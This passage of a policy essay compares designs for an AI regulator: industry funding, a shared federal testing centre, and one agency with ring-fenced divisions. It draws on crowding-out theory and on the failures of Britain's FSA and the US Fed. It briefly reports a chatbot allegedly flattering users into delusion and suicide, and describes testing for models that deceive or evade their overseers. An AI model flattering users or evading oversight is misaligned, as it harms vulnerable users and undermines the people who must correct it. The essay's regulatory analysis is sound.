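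These are failures of consumer protection, since FINRA spends much of its time on how brokers treat their customers. Supporters of a body limited to frontier risks have therefore based it on an organization that does a good deal of consumer work. Industry funding is probably more dangerous in AI than in brokerage, because cheated investors complain and SLCG could count their complaints. If an evaluator set an easy test for biological weapons, outsiders might not notice until someone used the model.

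FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, but a frontier body might start with a handful, as Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy points out in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). If five companies paid equal shares and one left, the body would lose a fifth of its budget. Hoefer still supports the idea, provided the government has the final say and any compulsory scheme expires after five years unless Congress renews it.

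Thomas would collect the money from companies that sell computing power, within limits set by law, so that no single developer could threaten the budget. He would also give independent members a majority on the board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would direct the industry's money to shared testing equipment. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, describes a similar reform in accounting, where the international standards board was a club of the profession for 25 years. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, it changed to full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew their pay from a separate foundation.

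Industry funding need not compromise a frontier body if the companies cannot choose the evaluators or stop paying. Hassabis's voluntary phase would lack that protection, because a developer that disliked its results could withdraw its model and its money. A combined regulator that depended on industry fees would face the same pressure, including in its consumer cases.

### The harms outside the mandate

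In his essay, Hassabis does not say who should deal with the harms his proposed body would leave out. A small company's companion chatbot would fall below the threshold, as would many of the tools people use to clone voices or make sexual deepfakes. In the United States, the FTC and the state attorneys general could keep handling these cases under existing law. Canada was in a weaker position when Owen testified, because the two bills he wanted to use had not become law.

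Harms from frontier models that fall short of catastrophe are harder for a separate safety body to handle. GPT-4o, for example, allegedly flattered people into delusion and suicide. A frontier body could have had the country's best testers examine the model for weeks before release. But tests for deception look for a model that misleads the people overseeing it, and GPT-4o's alleged fault was agreeing too readily with its users. A tester who noticed this might have had no duty to tell a consumer agency, and secrecy rules could have forbidden it.

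Thomas would make coordination between agencies part of the supervisor's job but does not say what information the supervisor should share. A law creating a frontier body would have to specify which findings go to consumer officials and whether those officials may use them in court.

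## Two compromises between one agency and two

Congress has two options besides a merger and a new frontier body. It could leave enforcement with the agencies that already do it and give them a shared technical centre. Or it could make a single agency responsible for both consumer harms and frontier AI safety, and keep the two divisions separate by law.

### Existing agencies and a shared testing centre

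In the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 20, 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely instead on existing regulators with expertise in their sectors and on industry-led standards. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorsed this approach as part of a "light-touch" policy.

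To address consumer harms, the White House asked for age checks on AI services that children are likely to use, features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation, and more help for the police against AI impersonation scams. On frontier models, it asked mainly that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand what the models can do and to plan for any dangers, in consultation with developers. It did not ask for any power to act on what those agencies learn.

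States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, but could no longer regulate AI development. Kansas could still sue over a chatbot that harmed a teenager, but neither Kansas nor any new federal agency could write rules for how OpenAI trains its models. None of this had become law by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

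The idea of a shared centre comes from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the plan gives CAISI, the federal testing centre, the lead on national security testing. It also directs regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. Combined with the March framework, the plan provides a workable outline in which existing agencies enforce the law and one centre does the difficult testing.

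Sharing a centre makes sense because good evaluators are scarce. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that an evaluation body needs concentrated expertise because the alternative is "a form of capture". An agency that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's account of what the model does.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told the Senate Commerce Committee on April 15, 2026 that his agency should "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". He said that current law does not allow this and that Congress has to write the rules. Until then, the FTC would pursue people who use AI for fraud and companies that exaggerate what their AI products can do. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of the hearing also includes his reply to a question about putting college sports under the FTC. He complained that some in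 Congress use the agency for "a grab bag of miscellanea", and said that it has less expertise the further a task is from competition and fraud. He gave a horse-racing law as an example, though he admitted that the FTC had "gotten good at it".

By October the FTC was investigating frontier developers. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, and on October 26 it required Anthropic executives to testify, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry also covers METR, an outside group that both companies used to analyse incidents with their AI agents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency is exploring possible violations of consumer protection law. As of early November it had taken no formal action against either company.

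Ferguson had already told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems were following instructions and not acting on their own. That technical judgment is important because it bears on whether a company misused its model or lost control of it. When he praised his staff to the senators in April, he listed litigators, investigators, economists, statisticians and paralegals. An agency with that staff would have good reason to ask a testing centre for a second opinion.

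### Requesting a test

Suppose the FTC suspects that a company assured parents its chatbot would not encourage self-harm, even though the company's own tests had shown that it would. The FTC's lawyers would first turn that suspicion into something an engineer can measure, such as how often the version on sale last March encouraged self-harm in a long conversation with a simulated depressed 15-year-old.

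They would then send the request to the centre under a written agreement. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, signed an agreement with CAISI in March 2026. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes the centre as helping agencies measure how AI tools perform before and after they put them to use. For the FTC, the centre would obtain the chatbot, run hundreds of simulated conversations, have clinicians judge the replies, and then write a report. If the FTC sued, an evaluator would explain the results to a judge.

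The GSA can get companies to cooperate because it is a customer. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* mentions a draft contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate a supplier's AI. A company that wants the sale will probably accept the clause, but one that expects the FTC to sue it has good reason not to cooperate with that agency.

The centre could test the current public version through an ordinary account, but it would need the developer's help to get last March's version or one without safeguards. Testing the version without safeguards would show whether the fault lay in the model or in its filters. CAISI announced in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers frequently gave it models with reduced safeguards. They did so voluntarily. The FTC has compulsory powers, and National Law Review's *FTC Launches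 Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* describes orders that nine companies must answer within 45 days. But those orders are for reports and documents, and it is uncertain whether a court would let the FTC demand a working copy of a model for another agency to test.

The centre might also turn the request down. Its main subjects are cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, in partnership with the centre, published a benchmark called DualChem in October to help agencies judge risks in chemistry. A study of depressed teenagers would need new tests, and the centre has no legal duty to prioritise them over testing the next frontier model.

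The centre has no permanent basis in law, so the White House can easily redirect it. In June, officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration reportedly planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Other countries have not connected their testers to enforcement either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that 11 had set up an evaluation body, but none had assigned that body to monitor breaches of their AI prohibitions.

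Even a finished report might be useless in court. Federal judges admit expert evidence only if the method behind it is reliable, and the defendant can question the witness and ask for the underlying data. The company would want every prompt, every failed run and the scoring rules, which the centre might refuse to hand over because it wants to keep its prompts secret from developers. The company would also argue that the model tested differed from the one the teenager used. Tests of cyberattack ability would be even harder to use, because the June order set up a classified process for them (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*) and consumer lawyers might not be able to read the results.

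Investigators can still use a report that is inadmissible in court to decide which of the company's records to demand. Those records are often better evidence because they show what the company knew. Congress could fix some of the other problems with a short law. It could require the centre to answer a regulator's request by a deadline or explain its refusal, let the regulator compel access to a named version of a model, and fund a team that tests for court cases using methods it can disclose. This would reduce the goodwill on which voluntary testing depends.

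The best objection to a shared centre is that it could find a grave danger that no agency had the power to stop. The FTC would need to find a deceptive or unfair practice before it could sue, and the June order expressly does not authorize a licensing or preclearance requirement. Supporters can reply that a forensic laboratory does not need the power to arrest anyone, and that the government did act against Anthropic in June. But it had to use export controls, which Congress wrote for a different purpose. If Congress gave the centre, or the department above it, a proper power to stop a release, Congress would have created a separate frontier body.

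### Pooled expertise and sector knowledge

Ireland faced a similar choice over which authorities should enforce the European Union's AI Act. Answering the government's questions in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) thought a central authority could build up expertise and resources in one place and give companies a single office to deal with, instead of several that might contradict one another. Sector regulators might offer better access to knowledge of their own fields but would be harder to coordinate. They also suggested a formal forum for cooperation between regulators, which Britain already has.

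The list of products already under EU safety law has 18 categories, from toys and lifts to medical devices, and roughly ten Irish bodies share responsibility for them. A central AI authority would have to build up specialist knowledge of all these products or keep consulting the bodies that already regulate them.

Lewis and colleagues offered this as advice and did not measure how either arrangement performs. They were also writing mostly about products such as hiring software and medical devices, where sector knowledge matters a lot. It matters less for frontier risk, since no existing regulator has decades of experience with models that evade their overseers. Pooling the people who test frontier models would therefore sacrifice little expertise, while moving medical or financial cases to a general AI agency could sacrifice a lot. This favours the shared centre over a full merger. Lewis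 and colleagues gave more space to the advantages of a central authority, but even they wanted several "sandboxes", or supervised trials of new AI systems, because a single one could not cover such different uses.

### One agency with separate divisions

A legislature that still wants a combined regulator could divide it internally. New York has put its office for large frontier developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, as Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) notes. The statute would have to protect the frontier staff, because a new agency head could quickly undo a division that existed only on an organisation chart.

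The law should give each division its own purpose and duties. The frontier division's purpose might be to reduce the chance of severe harm from the most capable models, and its duties would include evaluating each new one before release. This would give a divided agency some of the accountability that comes with a narrow mandate. The duties matter more than the purpose, because an agency can claim to pursue a broad purpose while committing almost no staff or effort to it.

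The frontier division would also need a budget for salaries and computing that the agency's head could not divert to other work. Thomas estimates $100 million a year for 100 evaluators, and a head who needed staff for a wave of chatbot lawsuits would be tempted to use that money. The rule would also have to cover lending staff, since an engineer who spends six months helping with a consumer case may still appear in the frontier accounts. Congress could still cut the division's budget.

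A deputy head with a fixed term should run the division, and the agency's head should not be able to reassign that person. This would protect a deputy who refused to lend out engineers or insisted on reporting an unwelcome test result, but it might not protect the deputy from the president. Federal law allows a president to remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump fired two in March 2025 without citing any of these. The White House also forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISI.

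Separate performance reports would make neglect easier to see. Senator Ted Cruz opened the April hearing by congratulating Ferguson on returning more than $3.2 billion to consumers in a year, and any joint report would probably begin with a figure like that. The frontier division should have to state which models it tested, how long before release, what developers fixed and how many incident reports nobody had read. The secret parts could go to a few members of Congress with security clearances. Outside experts would also need to check a sample of the evaluations, because a count doesn't show whether they were done carefully.

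The last rule would govern how the two divisions share data. Evaluators who found that a model reinforced users' delusions would have to send the consumer division a summary within days, but would keep the details of weapons tests to themselves. Consumer lawyers who needed evidence would demand the company's records or have someone repeat the test in a way that met court standards. The consumer division would send complaints and chat records to the evaluators with the names removed. This would reduce the conflict between secrecy and open lawsuits but not end it, since a judge might still treat the two divisions as one party and order the agency to produce the whole file.

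With all five rules in force, one agency head would still decide which division got the best lawyers, what to tell Congress and which problem to deal with first when several arose at once. Agency heads tend to respond to whoever questions them. Senator Marsha Blackburn had once berated the FTC for not enforcing a law against ticket-buying bots, and in April Ferguson assured her that she had been "heard loud and clear" and that two cases were in court. An accountable official should respond this way, but it would tend to favor consumer harms over frontier AI safety, because angry concertgoers write to their senators and very few people will write about a safety evaluation that never happened.

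Critics can fairly say that rules strong enough to work would in effect create two agencies, and that weaker ones would leave an ordinary combined regulator. In finance, several countries have set up two separate agencies, a design known as twin peaks. The best reply is that a divided agency would still have one person to settle conflicts, such as how long developers should keep users' chats, and one office to receive incident reports. A new frontier division could also start work sooner than a new agency, because it could borrow the parent agency's lawyers and, if Congress agreed, its subpoena powers. This is a good argument for a small country or a state, but it is less convincing for the FTC, whose chairman has already told Congress that the agency does worse at tasks far from competition and fraud.

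## Why consumer cases could crowd out technical evaluation

A frontier division needs rules to protect its staff and money only if the head of the agency would otherwise move them to consumer cases. Such a move is an example of crowding out, in which one task loses staff, money or leaders' attention to another task in the same agency. Crowding out can happen even when the head is honest, hard-working and convinced that evaluation matters.

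### Work that overseers can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills much better than curiosity, so critics expect teachers paid this way to spend less time developing curiosity. The pay encourages effort but also shifts it from one duty to another.

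In their model, the best reward for the duty that an employer can measure is B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂), apart from an adjustment for risk. B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured duty, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. The fraction is the effort that the unmeasured duty loses when the worker puts one more unit into the measured duty. If the duties barely compete for time, the fraction is near zero and the reward should be large. The reward should be much smaller, and can even be negative, when almost every extra hour comes out of the unmeasured duty and the fraction is near 1.

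They also consider a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care. If careless work would make the job worthless, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. Any bonus would lead the builder to stop taking care, whereas a builder on a fixed price will still put reasonable effort into both care and punctuality.

Senator Cruz congratulated the FTC on returning $3.2 billion. Praise like this gives a regulator some incentive to favor cases that produce refunds over technical evaluation. By this reasoning, Congress should praise refunds less, but senators are unlikely to do so.

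Another remedy is to give consumer cases to one agency and technical evaluation to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two identical workers who put in different amounts of effort should give one the tasks that are easiest to monitor and the other the hardest. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without harming the second worker's tasks. But their model leaves out any benefit from having the same person do two related tasks, which is a large part of the case for a combined regulator. Their result is therefore a reason to separate the work, but it doesn't establish that separation is better overall.

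In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applies this theory to federal agencies. Congress can reward or punish an agency through hearings, budgets and changes to its powers, although these are cruder incentives than a salesman's commission. He concludes that agencies will neglect a goal that is hard to measure when it competes with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if officials work hard and industry has not captured the agency. It is enough for Congress to be unsure whether the agency shares its aims, because Congress will then judge the agency by what it can measure.

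Biber gives several reasons why an agency often won't try to measure the neglected goal better. Some things are too expensive to measure, and others depend on personal judgment. Agencies also pay less than private firms, so they attract people with a clear mission and a shared profession, who may care little about measuring anything else. The Forest Service, for instance, was slow to collect information on wildlife after Congress told it to look after more than timber. A consumer agency that adds a few machine-learning engineers to a staff of litigators could well have the same difficulty.

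### Fire alarms and police patrols

Congress tends to hear about consumer harms before it hears about neglected evaluations. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which it relies on citizens and interest groups to notice a problem and complain. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Its example of a fire alarm is the 2014 scandal over veterans who died while waiting for care, which led to investigations by both parties and a new law.

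Fire-alarm oversight makes sense when the people affected know more than Congress does, and it also suits politicians. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes it as the kind of oversight that makes headlines, and cites political scientist Morris Fiorina's view that members get little political reward for the time they spend on oversight.

The parents of a child harmed by a chatbot can call their senator. But if an agency gives its evaluators three days with a new model instead of three weeks, nobody outside the agency may know, and the developer has no reason to complain about an easy review. The short review may have been a mistake even if the model turns out to be safe.

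Frontier risks do draw attention once something has gone wrong, as the Hugging Face break-in did. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But these reports come only after a model has failed. To learn when evaluation is being neglected, a legislature could let evaluators report to it when their agency cuts their time or takes away their engineers.

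### Duties to answer complaints

A legal duty to answer complaints would increase the pressure. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, privacy authorities must handle the complaints they receive, and a person who hears nothing about a complaint within three months can go to court. An agency with that duty and no similar deadline for evaluations would have a legal reason to put complaints first, even minor ones.

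The pressure is weaker in the United States. The FTC collects reports from the public but does not resolve individual complaints. People can sue to force an agency to act, but *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) notes that such suits rarely succeed and that even a successful one usually leaves the agency much discretion. A new AI law could keep that discretion or give evaluations their own deadlines.

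Complaints can distort consumer work too. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) points out that officials may give in to a consumer's unjustified demand just to avoid a complaint. In his model, agencies guard against this partly by ignoring some legitimate complaints. Doing so might protect evaluators' time, but it would leave some people the agency was supposed to help without that help.

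### An illustration with 100 staff

This example uses invented numbers. An agency has 100 staff and assigns c of them to consumer cases and e to evaluations. The public value of their work is √c + 2√e. The square roots mean that each extra person adds less than the one before, since the agency does the most useful work first. The 2 means that evaluation is worth twice as much as casework when both have the same number of staff.

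The split is best when moving a person either way would gain nothing. With c people on casework and e on evaluation, an extra person adds about 1/(2√c) to casework and 1/√e to evaluation. These are equal when e is four times c, so the agency should put 20 people on cases and 80 on evaluations, for a value of 22.4.

If overseers see 80% of the value of cases but only 20% of the value of evaluations, an agency that tries to maximise what they see will maximise 0.8√c + 0.4√e. It will put 80 people on cases and 20 on evaluations, the reverse of the best split for the public. Although everyone works just as hard, public value falls by a fifth, to 17.9.

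A ring-fence, a legal rule that reserves staff for one task, could keep 50 people on evaluation. The agency would assign the other 50 to consumer cases, and the value would rise to 21.2. That would recover about three-quarters of the loss, even though an even split is not ideal.

Better-informed overseers could do the same. If they saw 40% of the value of evaluations instead of 20%, the agency would choose 50 and 50 on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson reach a similar conclusion about courts and White House reviewers who can veto an agency's rules but see only part of the work behind them. In their model, the agency puts too much effort into what the reviewer can see and too little into the rest. Giving the reviewer more expertise or making disclosure easier helps, but forcing the agency to disclose more does not, because it has no wish to hide good work. A frontier division's annual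 report would therefore change little unless somebody in Congress could tell a thorough evaluation from a poor one.

The result depends heavily on the choice of 2 in the formula, which nobody has measured. If evaluation were worth only half as much as casework at equal staffing, the best split would be 80 people on cases and 20 on evaluations. An agency without a ring-fence would put fewer than two people on evaluation, yet reserving 50 would raise the total only from 10.5 to 10.6. The case for a large ring-fence therefore depends on believing that frontier evaluation is very valuable.

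### If consumer cases bring in more staff

Supporters of a combined regulator can reply that popular consumer work would make the whole agency bigger. Suppose it grows to 300 people and, with the same overseers and no ring-fence, still assigns a fifth of them, or 60 people, to evaluation. A stand-alone frontier body that could win funding for only 40 people would do less evaluation, even with all of them working on it.

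| Arrangement | Staff on cases | Staff on evaluation | Public value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staff, best split | 20 | 80 | 22.4 |
| 100 staff, no protection | 80 | 20 | 17.9 |
| 100 staff, 50 reserved for evaluation | 50 | 50 | 21.2 |
| 300 staff, no protection | 240 | 60 | 31.0 |
| 300 staff in two agencies | 260 | 40 | 28.8 |
| 300 staff, 150 reserved for evaluation | 150 | 150 | 36.7 |

This reply is serious because a combined agency can neglect evaluation badly and still do more of it than a small specialist body. In the example, the combined agency does more than the 40-person body once it has more than 200 staff. If the specialist body could get 80 people, the combined agency would need more than 400.

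But the reply assumes that overseers still see a fifth of the value of evaluations after consumer cases triple the staff. The scandals that bring in the money may also take up more of the overseers' attention. If they saw less than about 16% of the value of evaluations, the agency of 300 would put fewer than 40 people on them. At 10%, it would assign about 18, fewer than when it had only 100 staff. The example also treats the extra staff as free, although Congress could have spent the money on something else.

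Going by the table, a legislature should try for both growth and a ring-fence. That may be hard, because politicians who vote for money to help defrauded pensioners will want it spent on pensioners.

### When crowding out fails

The illustration assumes that an agency cares only about what its overseers can see, but real officials usually care about the work too. If the agency gave equal weight to the true public value and to the part that overseers see, it would put 64 people on evaluation and 36 on cases. The public value would then be 22.0, almost the best possible. An agency head who wants good evaluations could therefore provide much of the protection of a ring-fence, at least until a successor takes over.

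Litigators cannot test a model for cyberattack skills, and engineers cannot try cases, so the crowding-out argument is wrong to assume that staff can do either job. In the short run, this difference in skills protects evaluation, although a manager can still lend engineers to a consumer case. Crowding out is more likely over several years, as the agency replaces departing engineers with lawyers.

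The two jobs would compete less if consumer cases produced information that improved evaluations, or if evaluations produced information that helped with consumer cases. Under the theory, when effort on one duty makes the other easier, rewarding the visible duty also helps the hidden one. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model and finds that conflicting missions make an agency's priorities less clear, but that one agency can still outperform two when the tasks need coordination. The case for a single regulator therefore depends partly on how often consumer and frontier staff need to coordinate.

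Statistical evidence from real agencies gives the theory some support. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that, across a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programmes perform worse. Much of the trouble seems to arise when an agency has to support and restrain the same people. That explanation applies poorly to a combined AI regulator, which would be restraining AI companies in both of its jobs. It would apply better if Congress also asked the regulator to promote the American AI industry. According to the study, separating missions inside an agency can also lead to neglected goals or poor coordination, so dividing the regulator internally would not entirely solve the problem.

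Biber raises the more basic doubt that if Congress keeps rewarding an agency that neglects a goal, Congress may be getting what it wants. Voters might reasonably prefer helping people who have already lost their savings to paying for more tests of a model that may never hurt anyone. The agency would then be following instructions, and calling the result crowding out would just express disagreement with the voters. The complaint is fairer when a law requires thorough evaluations and the agency quietly cuts back on them.

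Giving each agency a single purpose isn't always wise either. Lee (2019), a law professor, argues that this "core mission" approach has major drawbacks. An agency that concentrates on one mission attends selectively to its other duties, and a Congress that wants every agency to have one mission must keep assigning new problems to new or existing agencies. Biber also thinks splitting agencies has limited use, because some goals are too closely connected. He writes that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land.

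### Pressure on a frontier-only body

A separate body might still face consumer disputes. The policy writer Dean Ball argued this in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, when California was considering SB 1047. The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division that received safety certificates from developers but could not approve models.

Ball imagines that the division starts with little to do because the expected catastrophes do not occur. Parents then begin teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and teachers' unions ask whether the models are biased or follow the state curriculum. The division has no authority over these questions, but it has the relevant expertise and wants to protect its budget. It starts looking for faults in the developer's safety certificate, perhaps with a subpoena, and legislators reward it with more staff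 and wider powers.

Ball told this hypothetical story to argue against regulating models at all, but it still supports the idea that budget pressure leads officials to focus on disputes that politicians care about. It also weakens the case for a separate body, because an agency without a consumer division would face the same pressure. One part of the story is now less plausible, because after the Hugging Face incident a frontier body would have plenty of real failures to study and its staff would be less likely to go looking for work.

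In a reply to a reader on Hyperdimensional, Ball said that if the risks never appeared, the state would be left with "two dozen government-employed 'LLM police'" and a waste of money. But a body that had prevented every disaster would look much the same. Its head would struggle to justify the budget by citing attacks that had not happened, and might take on more visible work to keep the body going. Performance reports would help, but if they counted fixed flaws, evaluators might try to raise that count by favouring many small, easy discoveries over one difficult investigation.

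### Data on staffing and output

If the agency records staff hours by task and not just by division, those records should show whether consumer cases are crowding out technical evaluation. The number of evaluation hours matters more than their share of the total. For example, only a fifth of the staff in the agency of 300 work on evaluation, but that is 60 people, compared with 20 in the unprotected agency of 100.

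Researchers should also compare the hours in staff records with the results in the agency's performance reports and with the time evaluators had with each model. If hours stayed the same but tests became shallower, the staff records alone would not show the decline.

The best time to look for crowding out would be just after a surge in complaints that had little to do with frontier models, such as a wave of voice-cloning fraud by people using small, older systems. If total staff stayed the same and evaluation hours fell in the following months, crowding out would be the likely explanation. Evaluation hours could also fall because developers released few models, so researchers could compare the agency with a testing body that handles no consumer complaints, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The Hugging Face incident would be a poor test because it created work for lawyers and evaluators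 at the same time.

Hiring records would show slower changes. If an agency filled its vacancies for lawyers within weeks and left engineering posts empty for a year, the cause might be crowding out or just low pay. Comparing the salaries it offered with those at a stand-alone testing body would help tell which. Researchers could also check how often the agency's head met the evaluators and how many questions legislators asked about their work. They would need the same records from before the surge, so a new regulator should start keeping them when it opens.

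## What happened in agencies that held two missions

Older agencies seldom kept staffing records detailed enough to show whether one mission crowded out the other. The evidence from outside AI comes mostly from inquiries into disasters, interviews with officials and one large set of performance scores. The inquiries are also a skewed sample, because they examine agencies after failures and leave out those that handled both missions well.

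### Britain's Financial Services Authority

Until 2013 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated almost all of British finance. It did both prudential supervision, which means checking that a bank has enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to repay depositors, and conduct supervision, which covers how firms treat their customers. Prudential supervision is closer to frontier oversight, since both try to prevent rare failures that hurt people who never dealt with the company.

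In September 2007 savers rushed to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. It was Britain's first bank run since Victorian times. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, ordered an internal audit the next month, and the FSA published a summary in March 2008. The auditors found that too few people supervised the bank directly and that they had not pressed it about the weakness of its business model. Managers had not properly checked the supervisors' work, and the FSA had not made full use of the information it already had.

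The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reports that the FSA's supervision of Northern Rock was thin. Until June 2006, the bank was supervised by a department that mostly handled insurance groups. It then moved to a team whose only other firm was an insurer, and was not grouped with other banks until February 2007. Three heads of department were responsible for it in that period, and none of them met its senior management.

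The division responsible was certainly overstretched. It was handling the takeover of one bank, rival bids for another, a large mutual insurer's conversion into an ordinary company, and the new international capital rules known as Basel II. Most of that work was prudential or close to it, so consumer cases do not seem to have caused the strain, and the audit mainly shows some prudential tasks crowding out others. The auditors also considered Northern Rock an extreme case, and the FSA's board doubted that better supervision would have changed the outcome.

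Parliament was harsher. In January 2008 the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* put most of the blame on the bank's directors but found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty". Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock* quotes the committee's complaint that the FSA had not allocated "sufficient resources or time". The committee wanted new powers over failing banks to go to a different authority because it thought regulation needed "creative tension". This argument for a second agency to challenge the first would apply even if the FSA had never handled a consumer case.

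A year later, the FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009) added consumer work to the explanation. Adair Turner, who had become the FSA's chairman in September 2008 as the crisis peaked, wrote that the balance between conduct and prudential work "now appears biased towards the former", at least in banking. He also warned that conduct work could crowd out prudential work, especially when a financial crisis seems remote.

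The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) is more definite. The British government had put £45.5 billion into the bank (RBS) to prevent its collapse in October 2008. A single FSA team had been responsible for both RBS's soundness and its treatment of customers, and in some cases the same people did both. The reviewers found that the attention of the FSA's senior managers "could be, and was in fact, diverted" to consumer problems that seemed more urgent. Many of these were old scandals in which firms had sold people unsuitable pensions, mortgage products and investments.

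This is the clearest official finding of crowding out in any of these cases, but it rests on the reviewers' judgment rather than a count of hours. The FSA was also explaining its own failure. An agency in that position may find it easier to blame the breadth of the job Parliament gave it than its own decisions, although the FSA blamed its decisions as well.

The report on RBS also gives other explanations that are at least as persuasive. Regulators around the world had agreed on capital rules that were much too weak, and the FSA's leaders believed that markets would largely correct themselves. Politicians wanted less supervision. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". When Prime Minister Tony Blair complained that the FSA was holding back business, its chairman wrote back to reassure him that only six people supervised HSBC,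 one of the largest banks in the world. RBS had about the same number. Since the FSA saw this figure as a point in its favour, it would probably have had too few bank supervisors even without its other duties.

Turner notes that the FSA greatly improved its prudential supervision of insurers between 2002 and 2004, and that this helped them withstand the crisis. The FSA had the same consumer duties at the time that supposedly distracted it from supervising banks. The most likely reason it did better with insurers is that Equitable Life, a large insurer, had nearly collapsed in 2000, whereas British banks had gone years without serious trouble.

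More attention to the banks might not have saved them either. American banks failed even though a single agency had more than 30 examiners on site at a bank the size of Citibank. A big British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors, even after the FSA hired 280 more staff. Canada supervised its banks with relatively few people and came through well. Turner found no clear relationship between how a country divided the work among agencies and how well it fared in the crisis.

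He therefore recommended keeping the FSA together but changing it internally to protect prudential work. He pointed out that reckless lending can harm the borrower and weaken the bank, so one supervisor may spot both problems. The FSA had already promised a minimum number of supervisors for each major firm, a simple ring-fence. The government went further and in 2013 replaced the FSA with the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which deals mainly with their conduct.

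An AI regulator could not repeat the FSA's arrangement exactly, because its engineers and litigators could not do each other's jobs. But the RBS reviewers described a diversion of senior managers' attention, which specialised staff would not prevent.

The FSA's overseers did not notice the problem. Britain's National Audit Office reviewed the agency in April 2007, and a Treasury minister took the results as proof that the FSA was "a world leader in a number of areas". The run on Northern Rock began less than five months later. If auditors could miss weak supervision of banks, which publish accounts, they could more easily miss weak evaluation of AI models.

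### The Federal Reserve and mortgages

In the United States, bank regulators neglected consumers. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve, the central bank, the power to ban unfair or deceptive practices by any mortgage lender. In 2001 the Fed tightened its rules on a narrow class of high-cost loans. It did not adopt broad rules until July 2008. These included a ban on making higher-priced loans without regard to whether the borrower could repay, and most of them took effect in October 2009. By then the market for subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, had collapsed.

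Four federal agencies both supervised banks and protected consumers, and one of them, the Fed, also set monetary policy. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012) describes how Congress moved most of the consumer work from all four to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. Congress formally placed the bureau inside the Fed, but gave it its own head, whom the president appoints, and a mandate only to protect consumers. The arrangement is a real example of a combined agency with a legally protected division, although the law protected the consumer work.

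The 14-year delay is consistent with the view that the Fed neglected consumer protection in favor of its other work, but does not prove it. Alan Greenspan, who led the Fed until 2006, generally trusted markets more than regulators. The Fed adopted the broad mortgage rules under his successor, Ben Bernanke, while it still had all its old duties, so a new chairman and a housing crash were enough to change its priorities without restructuring.

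It is also doubtful that the Fed put the soundness of banks first. At a congressional hearing in March 2010, critics complained that the Fed's focus on monetary policy had left too little attention for supervising banks. They cited Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had hidden its debts with accounting tricks even though government officials were working on site. Consumer protection may have ranked third at the Fed, after monetary policy and bank supervision, and the Fed may have been doing supervision badly too.

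The neglected consumer problem then became a prudential one, because banks ended up holding many of the loans that borrowers could not repay. Similarly, an AI regulator that dismissed complaints about a flattering chatbot as minor might miss an early sign that the developer's training methods were producing models that behave badly in more dangerous ways.

### Australia's twin peaks

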